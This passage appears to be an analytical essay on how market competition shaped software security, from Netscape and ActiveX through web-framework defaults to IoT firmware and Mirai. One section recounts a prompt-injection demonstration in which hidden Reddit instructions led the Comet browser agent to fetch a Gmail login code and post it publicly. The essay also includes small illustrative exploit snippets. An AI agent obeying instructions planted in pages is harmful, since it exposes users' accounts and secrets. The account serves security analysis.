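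The flaw looks more like a result of inexperience than of haste. Jeff Weinstein, who had taken over Netscape's security code after someone else wrote it, called the flaw a bad mistake and said he hadn't thought to examine that part. May (1995), in *Re: netscape's response*, quoted him on a cryptography mailing list and replied that the subject came up there constantly. List members had assumed that a modern product would use the accepted methods. Another Netscape engineer, Karlton (1995), in *"random" number seeds vs. Netscape*, considered it mostly a systems problem rather than a cryptographic one, because each operating system has different sources of unpredictable data. The code therefore needed two kinds of expertise, and nobody with both seems to have checked it.

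One piece of evidence for haste comes from Jim Bidzos of the encryption company RSA Data Security, who told reporters that he had offered to review Netscape's security before the first release and that Netscape had declined. A review would have taken time, but Netscape also had other reasons to keep outsiders away from its code. Weinstein ruled out publishing the full source code, citing lawyers and stockholders among other things. Rivalry can also weaken security through secrecy, since a firm that hides its code from competitors also hides it from people who might find its mistakes. After the flaw became public, Netscape asked RSA for a review, ElGamal asked outside experts to help with the fix (*Random seed*, 1995), and the company published the source code of the patch.

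When Netscape released version 1.1, it was trying to win a new market before anyone else did. If it hurried, Microsoft cannot have been the cause, because Microsoft had no browser on the market yet.

Most Navigator users had the free international version, which had a second weakness that more development time would not have fixed. US export rules limited that version to 40-bit keys, and volunteers had found one such key in as few as 30 hours by trying every possibility on spare computers.

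### Java applets

In mid-1995 Sun Microsystems released Java, a programming language for small programs called applets that a web page could send to the browser. Netscape soon announced that Navigator 2.0 would run them. Because an applet could come from anyone, the browser had to restrict what applets could do. One rule allowed an applet to connect only to the computer it had come from.

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found a way around Navigator's rule that an applet could connect only to the server it came from. Suppose an applet from attacker.com asks to connect to a made-up name in the same domain. The browser looks up the name, and the attacker's server returns two addresses, the attacker's and that of a mail server inside the victim's company. Navigator allowed the connection if any address on the list matched the applet's origin. The attacker's address matched,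 so the applet could connect to the mail server behind the company's firewall. The researchers built an applet that did this and then used an old mail-server flaw to run commands.

Sun and Netscape patched the hole, but a deeper flaw reopened it. Java's compiler, which translates a programmer's code into the form that browsers run, rejected certain dangerous constructions, but the browser's check accepted them. An attacker who bypassed the normal compiler could break the rules that all of Java's other protections depended on.

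Dean and colleagues attribute the flaws to coding errors, unexpected interactions between features and weaknesses in the Java language. They also found that neither Navigator nor Sun's HotJava had a formal security policy, so nobody could check either browser against one. Sun had spent several years developing Java, so Netscape's schedule cannot explain the weaknesses in the language. Netscape had even fixed some of HotJava's problems in Navigator, for instance by denying applets all access to the user's files.

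The race probably explains why Netscape Navigator, the most popular browser, included Java within months of Java's release, when outside researchers had only begun to examine it. Navigator 2.0 also still had a leak that Sun had promised to close. A follow-up report, *Java Security: Web Browsers and Beyond* (1997), also covered Internet Explorer and again found many flaws. Carelessness at Netscape alone therefore can't explain the flaws, but the race still might, because Netscape and Microsoft were both in it.

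### ActiveX

Microsoft answered Java with ActiveX. In *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues list both among the systems that users and developers loved but that raised serious security concerns. Java tried to restrict what programs sent by web pages could do, but an ActiveX control was an ordinary Windows program that, once running, could do anything the user could, such as read or delete files or install other software.

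Microsoft relied mainly on digital signatures. Before running a new control, Internet Explorer could show who had signed it and ask the user for permission. A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the program is safe, and most people had no way to judge its safety themselves. Dean and colleagues had already pointed out, in discussing HotJava, that users who see too many such questions may stop reading them and click "Okay" every time.

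ActiveX is the clearest case of a deliberate design choice among the three flaws. Another year of testing would have changed little, because ActiveX controls were working as Microsoft intended. Competition is still a plausible motive, since full access to Windows made the controls more powerful than applets and gave developers a reason to build websites that worked only on Windows. Anderson's argument that companies leave out strict security restrictions to attract developers to their platforms fits ActiveX better than his argument about rushing products to market.

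### Internet Explorer without a rival

Netscape had lost most of its users by the time Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001. Microsoft did not release another major version until late 2006. If new features were the main source of danger, five years with few of them should have made the browser safer. Old code can become safer, as OpenBSD's did when its developers slowly removed flaws from it. Microsoft had also changed its security policy across the company in 2002.

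Two counts show how exposed users still were. Schneier's *Internet Explorer Sucks* reports a study of 2004 that counted the days on which a browser had a publicly known, unpatched flaw that attackers could exploit remotely. Brian Krebs of the Washington Post counted the days in 2006 on which working attack code for a critical, unpatched flaw was publicly available, as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Brian Krebs on Internet Explorer Vulnerability Window* (2007).

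| Year | Browser | Days exposed | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Internet Explorer | 359 | 98% |
| 2004 | Opera | 65 | about 18% |
| 2004 | Firefox, all systems | 56 | 15% |
| 2004 | Firefox on Windows | 26 | 7% |
| 2006 | Internet Explorer before version 7 | 284 | 78% |
| 2006 | Firefox | 9 | 2% |

On at least 98 days in 2006, criminals were stealing personal and financial data through Internet Explorer flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Krebs based his figures on data from Microsoft and interviews with security researchers, according to iTnews' *Internet Explorer 'unsafe' for 284 days in 2006*.

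The fall from 98% to 78% isn't evidence of improvement, because the 2006 count required working attack code and the 2004 count did not. Comparing browsers in the same year is more useful. Counting days also avoids some problems of CVE totals, since ten flaws open on the same day add only one day.

A browser's popularity still affects how many days its users are exposed to attack code without a fix. Internet Explorer had roughly 80% of users in 2006, which gave people more reason to look for its flaws and write attacks. If attack code appeared for ten flaws in a year and Microsoft took four weeks to fix each one, with no overlap, users would be exposed for 280 days. Popularity could explain why attack code appeared for ten flaws, but not why Microsoft took four weeks to fix each one.

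A reader of TaoSecurity objected that the count starts when attack code appears, although a maker may have known about the flaw long before. This could make Mozilla look faster than it was. The objection is fair if the count is meant to measure how long makers take to patch flaws. It matters less for measuring users' exposure, since the danger rises sharply once anyone can download the attack. The count also stops when the maker releases a patch, so people who installed it late were exposed for longer than the table shows.

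The middle period was bad partly because of the race before it and partly because that race had stopped. Microsoft had won the first race with ActiveX and a browser built into Windows, and Internet Explorer 6 still had both. A patch to code that Windows shares can break other programs, so it probably needed more testing than a patch to Firefox. Some of the exposure in 2006 was therefore a delayed effect of the race. But Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world, and it could have hired more people to fix flaws faster or removed risky features sooner. It had less reason to do either until Firefox arrived, because it had no strong competitor to lose users to.

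### The second race

Competition returned in November 2004, when Mozilla released Firefox 1.0. Microsoft had earlier said that it would release no more standalone versions of Internet Explorer, but three months after Firefox's release Bill Gates announced Internet Explorer 7, and Microsoft heavily promoted its security improvements. The timing suggests that Firefox led Microsoft to reverse its decision, although worms and criminal attacks had also given the company reason to act.

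Mozilla had paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities since 2004. Such payments, called bug bounties, give researchers a legal buyer for flaws that criminals might also want. Clark and colleagues cite one estimate that the programme produced about 25% of the vulnerabilities found in Firefox, and another that Mozilla bought an average of six a month. The two roughly agree, because six a month for two years is 144, or 23% of the 617 flaws in their Firefox data. Some of those researchers might have reported their flaws without payment, so the bounty's effect may be smaller than 25%.

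In 2010 Mozilla and Google competed to offer larger rewards for reports of flaws in their own software. Google had introduced a bounty for Chrome that January, with a top payment of $1,337. In July Mozilla raised its standard payment from $500 to $3,000, and within a week Google raised its maximum to $3,133.70. These sums were small for Google.

Chrome's main contribution was its sandbox. Older browsers ran as one program with all the user's permissions, so an attacker could gain those permissions through a single flaw in the code that displayed pages. Google split Chrome into separate processes. The ones that handled web pages couldn't open the user's files or install anything, and had to go through a more trusted process for whatever they needed. An attacker who took over a page's process needed a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

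Suppose that over a year, attackers have a usable flaw in the browser's page-handling code on 30 days and a way out of the sandbox on 30 days, and that the two are unrelated. They would have both on about two and a half days (30 × 30 / 365). Without the sandbox, users would be exposed on all 30 days when the page-handling flaw was usable. Real flaws are not fully independent, and an attacker can save one until the other turns up, but the sandbox still greatly reduces exposure.

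Google built a sandbox into the first version of Chrome, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a newcomer must skip security to catch up. Internet Explorer 7 already had a weaker form of the same protection on Windows Vista. Competition on security did not make every rival match Chrome quickly. Firefox had nothing comparable for ordinary web pages until about eight years after Chrome's launch, partly because Mozilla had to rebuild a browser designed as a single program.

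Jo notes that Google also advertised security, promoting Chrome with the words "speed, simplicity and security". It is unclear how many people switched for security, because speed was easier to notice and Google could advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the web. The slogan does show that Google expected these qualities to appeal to users.

The browsers kept competing on features at the same time. Chrome and Firefox both began releasing new versions every six weeks, and Clark and colleagues found little sign that this harmed Firefox's security. Chrome also installed updates without asking users, which shortened the time they were exposed after a fix was released.

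### Browsers with AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have released browsers with built-in AI agents that can read pages, click buttons and use accounts the user is logged in to. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas that October.

The agent's model receives the user's request and the page's text together, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any in the page. An attacker can therefore put instructions for the agent in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. In August 2025 Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated this on Comet by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail account and posted both as a reply to the comment. Browsers normally stop one website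 from reading another, but that rule didn't help because the agent was acting as the user on each site.

The makers found the same weakness in their own tests. Before a trial of its Chrome extension in August 2025, Anthropic tried 123 attacks on its agent. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic opened the trial to only 1,000 subscribers at first. OpenAI's head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem when Atlas came out, and in December 2025 the company said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

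Those percentages are for the first products, and the models have changed several times since. But the agents available in late 2026 still have to read pages written by strangers to be useful. Their makers can limit what an agent may do, ask the user before a payment and train models to ignore planted instructions. Each measure lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If an attack worked 1% of the time and 100,000 agents read the page, it would still succeed about 1,000 times.

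Prompt injection is more like ActiveX than like Netscape's keys. The makers of AI agents knew about the weakness and released their products anyway, because an agent needs access to a user's accounts to be of much use.

### Whether the kind of rivalry matters more than its strength

Rivalry was strong in both browser races, but security was a selling point only in the second. Microsoft's research in the 1990s found that most people used whichever browser came with their computer or internet subscription. Microsoft won the first race by controlling those channels and attracting developers, and a safer browser would have helped with neither. Firefox and Chrome didn't come with Windows, so their makers had to give people a reason to download them, and security was a good reason after years of attacks on Internet Explorer.

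The companies also had different financial incentives. Internet Explorer earned Microsoft little directly, so Microsoft had less reason to keep spending on it once Netscape had lost. Mozilla and Google earn money from their users' searches, so they have reason to keep every user even without a close rival. Chrome had 53% of the market in 2017, but Jo thought it would be difficult to prove that Google would have provided more security with more competition, which few people would have said about Microsoft in 2006.

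Some of the improvement would have come anyway. Engineers knew far more about attacks in 2008 than in 1995, and computers had become fast enough to run a sandbox without a noticeable slowdown. Judge Jackson also thought that Microsoft might have spent close to $100 million a year on its browser even if it hadn't been competing with Netscape, so rivalry may not explain everything that happened in the first period.

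The AI browsers offer a partial test of whether better knowledge accounted for most of the progress in the second race. Their makers have modern tools, experienced security teams and three decades of browser flaws to learn from. If knowledge were the main factor, they would likely have kept agents away from users' accounts until they could stop planted instructions. Instead, they competed to offer a new ability and released it with a security flaw they had described themselves. The kind of rivalry therefore seems to matter more than its strength, but with only two finished races to compare, the evidence is suggestive at best.

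## Web frameworks before and after their defaults changed

Web frameworks handle tasks common to almost every website, such as reading a form, storing the answers in a database and displaying them on a page. PHP, a programming language made for websites, did much of this before frameworks became common. Developers tend to choose whichever of these mostly free tools gets a site running with the least work. This makes default settings important, because a convenience that is on by default ends up in thousands of websites whose developers never thought about it.

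### Variables that visitors could set

Early versions of PHP turned everything in a visitor's request into a variable in the program. The setting that controlled this, register_globals, was on by default. It saved typing, but it made code like this dangerous:

```php
if (check_password($pass)) {
  $logged_in = true;
}
if ($logged_in) {
  show_account();
}
```

After a wrong password, `$logged_in` should be empty and the page should show nothing. But a visitor who opened `page.php?logged_in=1` created the variable before the script's first line ran, and saw the account without entering a password.

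*A Study In Scarlet* (Clowes, 2001) showed that PHP's other conveniences made this much worse. PHP could load code from another website as easily as from its own disk. If a program loaded a file from the folder named in `$libdir`, an attacker could set `$libdir` to the address of their own server, and PHP would fetch and run the attacker's code.

Clowes blamed PHP's emphasis on rapid development and rich features. It attracted web designers who knew nothing about attacks, and it made code behave in ways that even careful programmers did not foresee. The programmers had tried to get security right in almost every PHP program Clowes had audited. Chris Adams replied on the same mailing list that bad programmers were at fault, not PHP.

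Clowes considered turning register_globals off the best single protection, but also the most painful, because it would break nearly every downloadable PHP program. Some of PHP's core developers agreed with the criticism, according to Suraski (2001), in *[Security] PHP 4.1.0 available*. Version 4.1.0, released in December 2001, kept visitors' input in separate arrays such as `$_GET`, so that programs could work without the old setting. In the announcement, the developers admitted that PHP made it "too easy to write insecure code", but said they had no plans to remove register_globals because most existing PHP code relied on it.

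PHP 4.2.0 turned the register_globals setting off by default in April 2002, and users objected within weeks. Marklund (2002) complained that a web host would not turn it back on, and a PHP developer answered that the old default had caused many security holes. In an earlier discussion on PHP's bug tracker (PHP, 2002), a user feared that the setting would be removed entirely, which happened in 2012. Until then, hosts could keep it on, and the new default didn't affect servers that already had a configuration file.

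### Visitors' text that runs as code

SQL injection and cross-site scripting have the same cause. A program inserts a visitor's text into a place where a computer expects instructions. SQL is the language for querying databases, and a program might look up a user like this:

```php
$sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '$name'";
```

If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That is true for every row, so the database returns every user. A parameterised query, `WHERE name = ?`, prevents this by sending the name separately, so the database never reads it as part of the command. Rails and Django protected ordinary queries from their first public releases in 2004 and 2005, although developers could still write unsafe queries by hand. Early Rails still put the text into the command, but marked any quotation marks in it as ordinary characters.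 The default therefore did not change on a single date.

In cross-site scripting, the visitor's text runs in somebody else's browser. Take a search page with this line in its template, the file that combines HTML with placeholders:

```html
<p>You searched for {{ q }}</p>
```

If the search term `q` contains a `<script>` tag, the browser runs the script as though the site's owner had written it. An attacker can put such a search into a link, persuade a logged-in user to click it, and steal the cookie that keeps the user logged in. Escaping prevents this by replacing `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a literal `<`. In early Django, a developer had to write `{{ q|escape }}` every time.

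SmileyChris (2006) suggested in *Proposal* that Django escape everything automatically. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, one of its lead developers, opposed this because it would break every existing template. Others disliked a framework that changed their data without their knowledge, or thought it would give people a false sense of security. One wrote that developers who forgot to escape should simply be more careful. A compromise was a tag that switched escaping on for part of a page, but another participant pointed out that people who forgot to escape would forget the tag too.

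Some also had bad experiences with magic_quotes, PHP's earlier attempt at automatic protection. It put a backslash before every quotation mark in a visitor's input, whether or not the text was going to a database. The setting applied to the whole server, so a forum that needed it off could not share a site with a blog that needed it on. Their objection to this badly designed default was reasonable, and Django's developers avoided the problem by letting programmers turn escaping off in individual templates.

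By the time of *Autoescaping* (Radziej, 2007), Kaplan-Moss had changed sides and spoke of "an almost moral obligation". James Bennett still disliked the idea but argued that if escaping were off by default, the people who needed it would never turn it on. Luke Plant, an experienced Django developer, admitted that he sometimes forgot to escape and said the same mistake had turned up in Django's own administration pages. According to Django's *AutoEscaping proposal*, the change went into the code on 14 November 2007. It reached most users with Django 1.0 in September 2008.

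One participant in this debate cited rival software as a reason to be safer, noting that Genshi, another template system, already escaped by default. On the day of Django's change, Faassen was amused that anyone thought it was news, since the older framework Zope had done the same for a long time (*zope has auto-escaping by default of variables to protect against XSS attacks*, 2007). Other projects were slower to follow. Willison noted in July 2008 that the template system Jinja2 had just added automatic escaping but left it off by default. Rails did not turn it on by default until version 3.0, in August 2010.

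### Form fields that nobody meant to offer

In Ruby on Rails, one line could save a whole form:

```ruby
user.update_attributes(params[:user])
```

Suppose the form has boxes for a name and an email address. A visitor can add `user[admin]=1` to the request by hand. If the database has an `admin` column, Rails fills that in too, which is called mass assignment.

Rails's creator, David Heinemeier Hansson, knew of the danger years before it caused a public embarrassment. When a reader warned that the example code in a blog post let users edit every property, he replied that this was the right behaviour nine times out of ten and that developers could handle the exceptions. The same post made convenience part of the case for Ruby, comparing its single line for all of an object's attributes with the 8 to 12 lines per attribute that languages such as C# needed.

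In early March 2012 Egor Homakov asked the Rails developers to make protection against mass assignment the default, and they replied that protection was the application developer's job. Days later Homakov used mass assignment to attack GitHub, a code-hosting site that runs on Rails. Homakov added a field with someone else's account number to GitHub's form for updating public keys, which identify a user's computer. The added field attached a key to the Rails project and let Homakov add a file to its source code. GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* reports that the company fixed the vulnerability 64 minutes after the attack and that Homakov had compromised three accounts. GitHub had some of the most experienced Rails programmers, so it was hard to argue that only beginners needed a safer default.

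Seventeen days after the attack, Heinemeier Hansson, writing as dhh (2012), in *Strong parameters*, announced the replacement that became the default in Rails 4.0 in June 2013. Developers now list the fields they will accept:

```ruby
user.update(params.require(:user).permit(:name, :email))
```

Forgetting the list used to leave a security hole. Rails now raises an error instead, so the developer will notice that the page doesn't work.

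### Whether the safer defaults show in the data

The numbers got worse at first. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (Christey and Martin, 2007) sorted the public catalogue of vulnerabilities by type of flaw.

| Share of the year's CVEs | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2% | 8% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 0.4% | 3% | 14% |
| PHP programs that load an attacker's code | 0.1% | 1% | 13% |

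The last row shows the attack Clowes described. It became far more common in the catalogue after PHP turned register_globals off by default. The increase is better explained by people searching more for the flaw than by programmers writing less careful code. Free PHP programs had multiplied, their source was public, and anyone could look for the risky pattern with a text search. Many of these programs also still expected the old setting.

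OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, gives a longer view.

| Edition | Injection | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6th | 4th |
| 2007 | 2nd | 1st |
| 2010 | 1st | 2nd |
| 2013 | 1st | 3rd |
| 2017 | 1st | 7th |
| 2021 | 3rd | counted under injection |
| 2025 | 5th | counted under injection |

Cross-site scripting fell in OWASP's rankings after 2007, which is consistent with the arrival of automatic escaping. This is weak evidence, though, because a problem's rank can fall when other problems grow, and OWASP combines test results with expert opinion and changes its categories between editions. In 2017, OWASP still reported cross-site scripting in about two thirds of applications.

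Even if the new defaults worked well, a survey of all websites would miss much of the benefit because many sites would still use the old ones. Suppose that 60% of sites built on an old default have a scripting flaw, compared with 20% of those built on the new one, and that owners rebuild a tenth of the remaining old sites on the new default each year. The share of all sites with the flaw would fall from 60% to 49% after three years and 34% after ten. A survey at three years would therefore show a modest drop, although the new default had cut the risk for new sites by two thirds.

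Comparing tools in the same year avoids some of this. *State of Software Security* (2020), by the code-scanning company Veracode, reported cross-site scripting flaws in about 75% of its customers' PHP applications and 22% of their Python ones. PHP prints text as it is unless the programmer or a framework escapes it, while Django and most other popular Python web tools escape it automatically. The gap fits this difference in defaults but exaggerates its effect, because many Python programs are not websites and have no pages to attack. WordPress, the free PHP program behind a large share of all websites, still shows the effects of the old default. Patchstack, a security firm that pays people to look for vulnerabilities, counted 7,966 new ones in WordPress and its add-ons in 2024, nearly half of them cross-site scripting.

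The Plat_Forms programs also suggest that safer defaults help. Protection that worked without a separate call left far fewer flaws than protection that programmers had to remember. The mechanism is simple enough, and the comparisons agree with it often enough, that the safer defaults very probably helped, though I would not put a number on the effect.

### How much of the early record was rivalry

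The dates help to separate ignorance from choice.

| Convenience | Public warning | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| register_globals | 2001 at the latest | PHP 4.2.0, April 2002 |
| Queries built from text | December 1998, in the hacker magazine *Phrack* | Rails and Django from the start |
| Unescaped output | February 2000, from the US emergency response team CERT | Django 1.0, September 2008; Rails 3.0, August 2010 |
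| Mass assignment | In the early years of Rails | Rails 4.0, June 2013 |

PHP's developers designed it in the mid-1990s, before anyone had published an explanation of SQL injection or cross-site scripting. They changed the register_globals default within a year of Clowes's paper. The original default came mostly from ignorance of the risks, though PHP's popularity made it harder to undo.

Lack of knowledge can't explain the original defaults in Rails and Django. Both frameworks appeared years after CERT's warning, and Zope had already shown that automatic escaping was practical. Their developers knew about the attacks and preferred convenience. Competition for users probably strengthened that preference at Rails, where brevity was a selling point. At Django, the recorded objections were mostly about compatibility and how much a framework should do automatically. A project without rivals would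 have faced those objections too.

None of these cases involves a maker bringing forward a release date to beat a competitor. They fit Anderson's account of platforms that place few demands on developers better than his account of a rush to market. An early lead still made unsafe defaults harder to reverse, because changing them would break the thousands of sites that had come to rely on them.

### The React flaw of December 2025

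React is a free library from Meta for building web pages. Vercel, a hosting company, makes Next.js, a popular framework built on React. With a newer feature called React Server Components, code in the browser can call a function on the server almost as if both were on one machine. React packs the call into a message. The server then unpacks the message into working objects, a step called deserialization, and runs the function.

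On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported that React unpacked data from requests unsafely. Sylvie, Davidson's research partner, explains that React failed to check the types of what it unpacked, so an attacker could reach functions built into JavaScript's objects. One crafted request, with no login, could run any code on the server. React (2025) gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and warned that a site could be vulnerable even if its developer had written no server functions. When so much is built into a framework, a flaw in it exposes every site that uses it, just as automatic escaping protects them all.

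The fix for React2Shell came out four days after the report. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, monitored 635 unused internet addresses and recorded no attacks before the announcement and a rapid increase after it. This method detects attackers who scan the whole internet, so it can't rule out an earlier attack on a few chosen targets. For most sites, though, the danger depended on how fast their owners installed the fix.

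Eight days after the first announcement, React (2025) disclosed more flaws in the same packages, where researchers had all started looking. It noted that follow-up disclosures are common after a critical flaw.

The dangers of unsafe deserialization were already known. Rails had a critical flaw of the same kind in January 2013, and OWASP gave unsafe deserialization its own entry in 2017. There are also signs that the feature was rushed. In May 2023, Abramov, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *React Canaries*, invited frameworks to adopt new React features before their stable release. That October, Next.js 14 presented server functions as stable, although DevClass pointed out that React did not yet include them in a stable version. The same month, Next.js (2023) acknowledged that security teams might struggle with such a new model and told developers to treat all arguments to server functions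 as hostile. The advice was sound, but React's own unpacking code ran before any check a developer could write.

However, the version that Vercel hurried out did not contain the vulnerability. The React team told users of affected test versions of Next.js 14 to return to the stable Next.js 14. The flaw was in later code, which reached a stable React release only in December 2024. Early adoption may have influenced the direction of later development, but the public timeline does not show that a deadline caused this mistake.

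### Frameworks for AI applications

Langflow is free software for building AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen. Users can write Python code for a box, and Langflow had a web address that checked whether the code was valid. To check a function, it defined the function in Python, which works out default values at that moment. This example would therefore run a command although nobody calls the function:

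```python
def f(x=run_command("...")):
    pass
```

Langflow had a flaw in a web address that required no login. The security firm Horizon3.ai published the details in April 2025, and by early May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. Langflow fixed it by requiring a login. In March 2026, Langflow disclosed a similar flaw in a feature that let strangers run a publicly shared application. The feature also accepted a stranger's own version of the application, including its code. The security company Sysdig saw attacks within about 20 hours of the disclosure.

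LangChain, a widely used library for AI applications, had a flaw closer to SQL injection. It saves objects as text and marks its own objects with the key `lc`. Until December 2025 it did not escape that key in ordinary data, so outside data containing the key could turn into a LangChain object when a program reloaded it. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the AI model to write such data, and might then obtain passwords and other secrets from the server. The fix escaped the key and changed a default, so LangChain no longer read secrets from the server's settings unless a developer enabled it.

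The route through the model was new, but web developers had known for decades to require a login before running a stranger's code and to keep data separate from instructions. Haste is one plausible reason the tools' developers forgot this, since LangChain appeared in October 2022 and many competing tools followed within months. Another is that people first used these tools on their own computers, where a missing login matters less, and later put them on the internet. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without internal records like Microsoft's emails. React's developers made much the same kind of mistake in a mature project funded by Meta, so it can happen outside a young and crowded market.

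## Scans and dissections of internet-connected devices

People who buy a cheap camera or router usually never see its firmware, the software built into the device, whereas a developer can read a web framework's source code before using it. Most of the firmware comes in a development kit from the chip's supplier. The kit includes the Linux operating system and much else, which the device maker adapts. Margins on such devices are thin, so the maker has little money to check code it didn't write.

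The lemons argument applies to these buyers. They also have less reason than most to care about security, because a hijacked camera usually keeps filming for its owner.

Many device makers publish firmware on their websites, so researchers can take apart thousands of products in the same way and check whether each program has a given protection. Unlike a CVE count, the result doesn't depend on how hard people have searched for flaws. But a program without the protection may have no flaws, so these studies measure how careful makers were more directly than how vulnerable their products are.

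### Copied code and copied flaws

For *A Large-Scale Analysis of the Security of Embedded Firmwares* (2014), Costin, Zaddach and colleagues collected about 32,000 firmware images, the files that makers release to install or update a device's software. They extracted 1.7 million files and found 38 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 693 images, so each flaw appeared in at least 18 images on average. *Firmware.RE* (Black Hat Europe, 2014) reports that they traced some of the flaws to 123 products by looking for similar files in apparently unrelated products, and that at least 140,000 affected devices were reachable over the internet.

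Costin later studied the web pages that owners use to configure their devices. SecurityWeek reports that the study found 9,271 vulnerabilities in 185 firmware images, from almost a quarter of the makers studied. That total is quite uncertain, because the researchers confirmed only 225 of the flaws by testing the running software. A code-scanning tool flagged the other 9,046 as possible flaws.

### Missing protections

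A compiler can add protections to a program that make its flaws harder to exploit. Suppose a router's login page reserves 32 bytes of memory for a username and an attacker sends 200. The extra bytes can overwrite the address of the code the program will run next. One protection, called a stack canary, is a secret number stored in front of that address. The extra bytes change the canary first, so the program detects the overflow and stops.

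In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues looked for five such protections, all available by 2005. They collected 18,020 firmware images from 38 vendors, unpacked 10,685 of them and checked about three million programs. For comparison, they ran the same checks on 34,000 programs from Debian, a version of Linux for ordinary computers.

| Protection | What it does | Device programs | Debian programs |
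|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Detects input that has overflowed its space in memory | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Non-executable stack | Stops the processor from running an attacker's data as code | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| RELRO | Locks a table that an attacker could use to redirect the program | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| Fortify Source | Adds size checks to risky copying functions | 22.5% | 55.6% |
| Position-independent code | Lets the system load the program at an unpredictable address | 11.6% | 94.0% |

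Even 29.7% is too high for a typical device, because more than half of the programs came from Synology and QNAP, which make network storage. Without those two companies' programs, only 3.3% had a stack canary. However, the comparison with Debian is a little unfair, because the Debian programs came from a recent release and some of the firmware was many years old.

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), a small non-profit, had already reported similar results in 2019. Its first report covered 6,000 firmware images from 18 makers. OODA Loop's *Huge Survey of Firmware Finds No Security Gains in 15 Years* (2019) quotes CITL's Sarah Zatko as finding "no evidence that anybody is making a concerted effort". The full data set had more than three million programs from 22 makers. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (2019) reports CITL's findings that no maker showed a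 positive trend in 15 years and that updates removed protections more often than they added them. Zatko also co-wrote the later study by Yu and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

In later data, the security of internet-connected devices looks closer to standing still than to the decline reported in Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward*. Yu and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 699 products' firmware. The share of programs with a stack canary rose in 83 products, fell in 121 and stayed the same in the rest. But a maker can lower that share just by adding new, unprotected programs. Nearly all of the roughly 279,600 individual programs that appeared in more than one version stayed the same, while 438 gained a canary and 284 lost one.

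Two protections did spread. Almost no device programs had a non-executable stack before 2010, but nearly all did by 2021. The share of kernels (the core of the operating system) with a canary rose from 0.4% of those built in 2013 and 2014 to 12% of those built in 2019 and 2020. Both improvements came largely from newer versions of Linux, so makers who updated it got them with little extra work.

### Home routers

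Surveys by Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, show faster progress on updates. *Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022) examined the firmware of 122 routers sold in Europe by seven brands and compared the results with the institute's 2020 survey.

In 2020 the average router had gone more than a year without an update, and the worst had gone more than five years. By March 2022 the average was 230 days and the maximum was just under three years. Some of the old routers may have dropped out of the figures because makers took discontinued products off their websites, but the median fell too.

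Other results barely changed. Of the 121 Linux kernels in the routers, 93 were versions that no longer received official fixes, and 27 belonged to a series first released in 2003. Compiler protections were about as rare as in 2020. But far fewer routers had login passwords written into the firmware, perhaps because of a European standard against universal default passwords. Of the 21 that still had them, 12 used "admin", "root", "password" or "amazon", which vom Dorp and Helmke could guess. They didn't check whether an attacker could reach a login that accepted these passwords.

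Estimates of known flaws in the kernels are disputed. In the 61 kernels that vom Dorp and Helmke could test by two methods, both methods matched a median of 58 serious flaws per kernel. One maker replied that at least 84% of the matches for its devices were false, partly because it had copied fixes from newer versions of Linux. If 84% of the 58 were false, about nine would remain.

At five of the seven brands, at least half the routers had received an update within the past 127 days, while at the other two the median time since the last update was more than 500 days. All seven sold cheap, mid-range and expensive models, so a brand's place in the market doesn't explain the gap. One router that cost less than €30 had received an update six days before the survey. The report anonymizes the brands and gives no other prices, so it can't show whether a brand's expensive models were updated more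 recently than its cheap ones. It also leaves out routers supplied by internet providers, which by one maker's estimate make up over half of the German market.

### Mirai

Weak firmware became a problem for the whole internet in 2016, when criminals hijacked cameras, video recorders and routers and controlled them together as a botnet called Mirai. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traced its growth by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. This worked because Mirai probed addresses at random, and its probes had an unusual feature that made them easy to recognise.

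It spread in five steps:

1. An infected device contacted random addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for typing commands on a remote machine.
2. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62. Most were factory defaults, with passwords such as "123456" or "xc3511".
3. If one worked, Mirai sent the address and login to a server.
4. A separate program logged in, identified the type of processor and installed a matching copy of the malware.
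5. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down rival malware, began scanning and waited for orders.

A device that accepted only one of the 62 logins had about a 16% chance (10/62) of being infected on any one visit and about an 83% chance of being infected within ten. With thousands of devices scanning, ten visits didn't take long. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again.

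The botnet appeared early on 1 August 2016. It had 834 devices within a minute, about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. For much of September it had between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began using a flaw in routers' remote-management software, and fell to around 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

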